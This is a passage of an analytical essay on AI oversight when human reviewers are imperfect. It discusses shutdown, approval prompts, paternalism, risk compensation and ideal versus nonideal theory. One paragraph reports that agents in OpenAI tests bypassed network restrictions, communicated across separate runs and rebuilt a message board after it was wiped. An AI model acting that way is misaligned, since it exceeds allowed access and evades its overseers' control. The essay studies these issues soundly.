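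The two sides are easier to reconcile if a machine treats refusals and approvals differently. It could obey every order to stop, but treat an approval as weak evidence that an action is safe and also run its own checks. It would then allow for inattentive users without gaining a reason to resist shutdown. However, mistaken orders would sometimes make it stop useful work. Stopping could be dangerous in a moving car but is usually tolerable for a coding agent.

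Even a perfect shutdown module needs someone to give the order. In Carey's example, suppose the person orders a faulty machine to shut down with probability c. The expected value is then

**0.9 − 2.4(1 − c)**

which is positive only if c is above 62.5%. With the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, it would be about −1.2. Accepting shutdown regardless of the person's competence solves the problem of a machine that won't listen, but not that of a person who doesn't notice.

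Recent incidents suggest that machines may also work around restrictions. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026. They also communicated across runs that were supposed to be separate. When OpenAI wiped the message board they were using, they built a new one, though this doesn't show that they would have resisted being switched off. The paper also describes a set of rules under which models must never resist correction or shutdown, but a developer would still have to test whether its models comply.

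### User monitoring in a laboratory's safety plan

Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on users to do some of this monitoring. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list systems that ask users for approval among their safer designs. They weigh the safety benefit of users' monitoring against the autonomy the system loses by asking.

User monitoring is only one layer of the plan. Shah and colleagues say they will use AI to help human overseers with sufficiently powerful systems. In case training fails, they also plan to restrict what a system can access and monitor it as if it were an untrusted insider. These layers could limit the damage if users approve without reading.

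*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expresses more doubt about individual approvals. It states that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long, complex sequences of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and lets developers relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

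The off-switch game supports this to some extent, because a person has less to catch when harmful actions are rare. But an agent's record is not enough to decide when it should stop asking a person. If harmful actions become ten times rarer but each does ten times as much damage, a person who catches them is just as valuable as before.

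## Objections: paternalism, lowered standards and the need for an ideal

### Treating adults as careless

Most of the redesigns so far require less of people than the safeguards they replace. An automated check blocks commands without waiting for the user, and a chatbot company makes adults prove their age. Some critics find this insulting. In *The AI Alignment Trap*, Gareth Davies (2026), a lawyer who manages legal risk for an Australian air traffic programme, complains that much of the talk about AI's effects on judgement "infantilises users" because it dwells on the tool's duty to be safe and neglects the user's duty to think.

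Davies points out that nobody tries to align a law library. If a junior lawyer copies a precedent without understanding it, the fault lies with the lawyer, not the library. A parent with a medical question needs only the judgement to recognize when to ask a doctor, not a doctor's knowledge. Davies believes people can learn this judgement.

The paternalism objection is most persuasive on behalf of careful users, who are inconvenienced because other people are careless. A developer who reads every command gains little from an automated check but still has to put up with its mistakes. An adult whom a companion chatbot would never harm may have to upload a passport to use it.

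Some of these restrictions aren't paternalistic, since paternalism means limiting people's freedom for their own good and these protect others. John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalistic limits in *On Liberty* (1859), still allowed society to restrain people from harming others. Invented citations harm a lawyer's client, and an agent that deletes code on a shared server harms the user's colleagues.

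Mill also thought it right to hold back someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. A user who approves the deletion of their own files without reading the prompt is in a similar position. They approved the command by reflex, so blocking it doesn't override a decision. It becomes paternalism if the user reads the explanation and insists, and the tool still blocks the command.

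Another reply separates limiting choices from changing defaults. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that institutions can steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. In 2003 Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed a test for such measures. Let q be the share of people who would make the mistake, B the benefit to each of them, and C the cost to everyone else. Leaving aside the cost of introducing it, a measure is worthwhile if

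**q × B > (1 − q) × C**

Suppose an automated check saves a careless user ten hours of repair work a year, and a careful user needs one hour to find out about it and turn it off. As a default, the check is worthwhile if more than one user in 11 is careless. If nobody can turn it off and its mistaken blocks cost careful users 20 hours a year, it is worthwhile only if more than two-thirds are careless. (The hours are invented.)

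But careless users can turn off a default too. Many Claude Code users already skip the permission prompts, and surely not all of them are careful. A default is therefore best suited to cases where the harm falls mainly on the users themselves and they can repair it. Age checks are harder to defend against the charge of paternalism towards adults, because they would lose their purpose if they were optional, so even careful adults have to complete them.

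Davies's position is closer to the designers' than the essay's rhetoric suggests. Davies accepts that guardrails have a legitimate function and calls for tools that raise counter-arguments, make uncertainty visible and prompt reflection. People who always reflected would not need such prompts. Air traffic controllers also work with alarms that warn them when two aircraft are getting too close, and giving them those alarms doesn't mean treating them like children.

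### Whether protection makes people careless

Davies's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that users will rationally put less effort into checking a product if the company presents it as safe. Guardrails would then gradually produce the carelessness that designers cite to justify them. Davies gives no data for this, but traffic safety researchers have studied the same idea for decades under the name "risk compensation".

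In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American rules on car safety had not reduced road deaths. He estimated that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, and some of his data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but harmed pedestrians. Similarly, in an experiment in Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and the drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply.

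Other studies find little risk compensation. In a 2003 study of American seat belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav concluded that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. A 2019 review by Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues covered 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets. Eighteen found no support for this, three were mixed and two supported it.

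A plausible explanation for the difference is that people adapt to protection they can feel. A driver notices better brakes at every corner, but a seat belt does nothing noticeable until a crash. If so, users should adapt more to an automated check that removes their prompts than to a filter that silently removes invented citations before an answer appears.

The harm from compensation also depends on how careful people were to begin with. Anthropic's testers let 86.4% of the planted commands through. If an automated check that stops 89% of them made such users stop reading altogether, only 11% would get through, so the users would still be much safer. But a user who catches 95% without the check would go from letting 5% through to letting 11% through, more than twice as many, if they stopped paying attention and relied on the check.

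Davies's argument is therefore strongest for careful users and weakest for the typical users the measurements describe. But earlier products may have taught those users to be careless. The testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and they may have arrived with habits from other software. People may also compensate by giving agents more work.

A developer could measure the effect by turning on the check for a random half of its users, planting a few fake dangerous commands that the check ignores, and comparing how many each half refuses. It would have to run the comparison for months to detect slow changes in habits.

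### Professor Procrastinate and the designer

The next objection is moral. Users could read the prompt and lawyers could look up the cases, so a designer who plans around their failure to do so seems to excuse a fault by treating it as unavoidable.

Philosophers discuss this problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original version to Holly Smith in 1978. A student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If Procrastinate declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If Procrastinate agrees but never writes the comments, the student will get no job. The question is whether Procrastinate should agree, given that the professor is able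 to write the comments but would not do so after agreeing.

Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0. Actualists judge an act by what would actually follow from it. Agreeing would lead to the outcome worth 0 and declining to the one worth 5, so they think Procrastinate should decline. Possibilists hold that people should do whatever is part of the best course of action open to them. Here that is agreeing and then writing the comments, which is worth 10, so they think Procrastinate should agree.

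Both views have awkward consequences. Possibilism implies that Procrastinate should agree even if the student's life depends on getting some job and agreeing would lead to disaster. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate also has a conditional duty to decline, given that Procrastinate won't write the comments.

Actualism seems to let people escape duties by having bad characters. In the encyclopedia's extreme example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists say he should kill one today, even though he could kill nobody.

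Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, defended a form of actualism on which the right act depends on which options are compared. Agreeing and writing is right when compared with everything else Procrastinate could do over the whole period, but declining is right when the only options are to agree or decline now. They therefore gave up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Travis Timmerman and a co-author defend a hybrid of the two views, which includes a practical sense of "ought" that takes a person's failings into account.

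A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute. In the version of the case in *Against Utopianism* (Enoch 2018), Procrastinate is asked to referee a paper for a journal and has an assistant who answers such requests. The professor still ought to accept and do the work on time, but the assistant knows that this won't happen and so ought to decline. A designer is in the assistant's position, because the designer decides what to ask of users and the users decide whether to do it.

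Possibilists can accept this too. When critics objected that a friend should advise Procrastinate to decline, possibilists answered that the friend must also do the best they can, which is to get Procrastinate to decline. Procrastinate's duty is unchanged, but others still need to plan for the possibility that it won't be met.

Enoch is responding to the philosopher David Estlund, who defends moral standards that people are unlikely to meet. Estlund points out that "I'm not going to" is no answer to someone who tells you what you ought to do. If a theory requires parents to treat all children impartially, and they could but won't, their refusal doesn't refute the theory. Enoch agrees when the person who has the duty is also the one who fails to meet it, but he argues that one person's failure can change what another person ought to do. A bystander may not have to jump in to save a drowning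 swimmer when a lifeguard is on duty, but does have to if he knows the lifeguard won't.

Planning for a mistake doesn't excuse it, so a lawyer who files cases a chatbot invented is still at fault, and a judge can still sanction the lawyer, even if the chatbot's maker should have expected the mistake.

But the same argument limits what a company can treat as given. A bank that could hire four more reviewers but says it won't is in Procrastinate's position, not the assistant's. It may treat its reviewers' tiredness at the end of a long day as a fact, but it may not treat its own refusal to shorten the day as one.

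The assistant may also be able to change what the professor does. If Procrastinate would write the comments with probability p, agreeing is worth 10p on average, so the assistant should agree whenever p is above one half. Weekly reminders might raise p from 0.3 to 0.6 and make agreeing the better choice. Users' catch rates can rise too. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the best prompt more than halved the share of violations that people approved. A designer who measured only the group with the plainest prompt would have underestimated what users can do.

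### When a measurement becomes an excuse

Weinberg, in *A Little Reality is a Dangerous Thing*, warns that theorists who pride themselves on realism are prone to this mistake. They start from the world as it is, and psychologists have found that people prefer existing arrangements simply because they exist. People also tend to believe that the world is just. In one experiment, participants tended to think that the winner of a random lottery had worked harder than a loser. A theorist with these biases may fail to notice an injustice, or may mistake a solvable problem for a permanent fact.

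A safety team can make the same mistake when it measures reviewers' performance. If it correctly finds that reviewers catch 60% of errors, it may conclude that people are bad at reviewing, when the cause is that each reviewer has two minutes per file. The rate depends on the workload as much as on the reviewers.

Walters makes a more radical charge in *Non-ideal Theory as Ideology*. Charles Mills had accused ideal theory of being ideology, meaning a distorted way of thinking that also helps to keep unjust arrangements in place. Walters argues that nonideal theory is open to the same accusation. Its proponents call for reforms that are feasible soon, and this choice of method excludes more utopian ideas before anyone has argued against them.

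Walters's example is Elizabeth Anderson's work on employers who dominate their workers, for instance by denying them bathroom breaks. Anderson proposes making it easier to leave a job, tightening the law on employers, giving workers constitutional rights and giving them a voice in the firm. All of these would improve the present economic system, but someone who thinks capitalism itself causes the domination will see them as endless tinkering. Walters says only that a method shouldn't settle the matter in advance, not that this critic is right.

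Nonideal design invites a similar criticism. Suppose a welfare agency finds that its officials miss half of an algorithm's errors. A team asked to improve oversight will probably redesign the screen or plant errors to test the officials. It may never ask whether the agency should use the algorithm at all, although that could be the most important question for the people the agency refuses.

This is a serious objection to how designers choose their options, but a weaker one to measuring what people do. A measured catch rate can be the best argument against using a system at all, and Green's proposal for institutional oversight would use evidence in that way. Evidence can serve that purpose only if not deploying the system is an option from the start. A team could also write down which facts it is treating as fixed, who could change them and what it would take to do so, so that a manager's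 decision about workload isn't mistaken for a law of psychology.

Neither critic wants to abandon realism. Walters, who admits to being one of the essay's targets, recommends moving back and forth between the two ways of theorizing, with no rule for when to switch. Weinberg sees ideals partly as a source of experiments. This suggestion seems more useful for safeguards, because a team can try an arrangement that looks unrealistic, such as giving reviewers only ten files a day, and see what it achieves.

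### Comparing designs without an ideal

Designers who give up the ideal of a perfect overseer may seem to lose the standard for judging one design better than another. In political philosophy, A. John Simmons made the most developed case for such a standard. Hendrix (2010) summarizes and partly disputes his argument in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*

One of Simmons's arguments is that we can compare the rules of two imagined societies fairly only if we assume everyone follows them. Any difference between the results then comes from the rules themselves. If some people break the rules, the results also depend on who breaks them and how often, so the comparison becomes indeterminate.

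This is a good reason to test safeguards with an ideal user as well as a real one. If a design fails even for someone who reads everything, training users will not fix it. Bean and colleagues did something similar when they gave chatbots the full medical scenarios. The ideal user's result is an upper limit rather than a prediction of how real users will do, and the gap between the two results shows how much depends on the users.

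Simmons also argues that policies for an unjust society should be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work, and should deal with graver injustices first. By "likely to work" he means likely to help bring about a fully just society, rather than to remove one particular injustice. It can therefore be right to choose a policy that is worse in the short term, if the one that seems better would permanently prevent full justice.

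For many safeguards, though, Amartya Sen is clearly right that one can compare two options without knowing what a perfect one would look like. Nobody needs a theory of perfect oversight to choose between a design that lets through eight dangerous actions a day and one that lets through four similar ones.

Simmons's point about dead ends still matters, because a design can change the people who use it. Suppose design A always lets through four dangerous actions a day. Design B teaches its users to recognize danger, and lets through six a day in the first year, four in the second and two in each year after that. A does better in the first year, but over five years B averages 3.2 a day and A averages four. Working this out takes a forecast but no picture of a perfect overseer, so Sen's approach can deal with much of the problem if the comparison covers a long enough period.

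Nonideal theory can't fully answer the objection that it needs an ideal. Some developers hope that people will always be able to understand and correct AI systems, while others expect automated checks to take over most of the work. The first group has a reason to have people practice regularly without AI, even if this lets through a few more errors for years. The second may see this practice as a waste. The two groups could agree on every measurement and still choose different designs, because they disagree about where oversight should end up.

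Hendrix suggests a compromise. Any judgement that something is an improvement rests on some idea of what is good, so an ideal may be logically prior, but people need not work it out before they start making improvements. Hendrix recommends starting with injustices that people already know how to reduce, partly because existing power relations can distort a theorist's picture of the ideal society. Safety teams can likewise start with errors they already know how to prevent, as long as they avoid changes that would be hard to reverse.

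### Whether the labels help

Some philosophers would rather drop the terms "ideal theory" and "nonideal theory". McPherson and Plunkett (2023), in *Conceptual Ethics and The Categories of “Ideal Theory” and “Non-Ideal Theory”*, argue that they cover too many different things to be useful. Theorists can idealize people's obedience, knowledge or emotions, either slightly or completely. An idealization that helps answer one question may lead to the wrong answer to another. For example, the best speed limit for drivers who always obey the law could be disastrous for actual drivers.

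McPherson and Plunkett think these terms make discussion less precise, when a technical term should make it more so. Two people may believe they disagree about ideal theory when one is talking about obedience and the other about distant goals. Pattison's claim that alignment is already nonideal, for instance, is about distant goals, not raters' abilities. Anyone can stop using the terms today, whereas redefining them would require many people to cooperate. McPherson and Plunkett recommend naming each idealization, stating how far it goes and explaining why it is there.

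Táíwò (2022), in *Uncommon Features*, argues that people, not models, make claims about the world, and that they go wrong when they draw conclusions a model doesn't support. People also use models for different purposes. Some models are meant to describe a thing accurately, some to predict what it will do, some to guide action and some to clarify what would be good. Only the first kind has to resemble its subject closely. Physicists can predict how a fluid flows with a model in which particles hop around a grid of hexagons, although no real fluid is built like that.

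Táíwò uses the argument to defend ideal theory against Mills. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu described an ideal African democracy based on consensus. He included few details of any particular country's history because he wanted principles that could guide a whole continent after colonial rule, not because he thought that history was unimportant.

The off-switch game fits this account well. Its theorem is true of the rational person it assumes, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a product is safe because its users can switch it off. Measurements need the same care. A hospital would also be drawing an unsupported conclusion if it expected its doctors to do exactly as well as Anthropic's testers.

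Táíwò's defence doesn't help a company that makes a safety claim, however. "A person reviews every output, so the system is safe" is a conclusion about the world, so the company can't reply that the attentive reviewer was only part of a model.

Writers of safety documents could therefore drop the word "nonideal" and refer only to false assumptions, with little loss. "We assumed that users catch 99% of dangerous commands, and they catch 90%" is clearer than the same point made with "nonideal". Writers would still have to say whether a false assumption matters, because some are harmless simplifications.

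The plain wording does leave out people's duties. An engineer who overestimates how often lawyers check their citations has made a false assumption, just like one who overestimates a sensor's range. But the lawyer, unlike the sensor, has a duty to check, and the client may have paid for it. The idea of partial compliance includes that duty and so raises a question that a corrected catch rate doesn't answer, which is who should make up the shortfall when people don't do their part.
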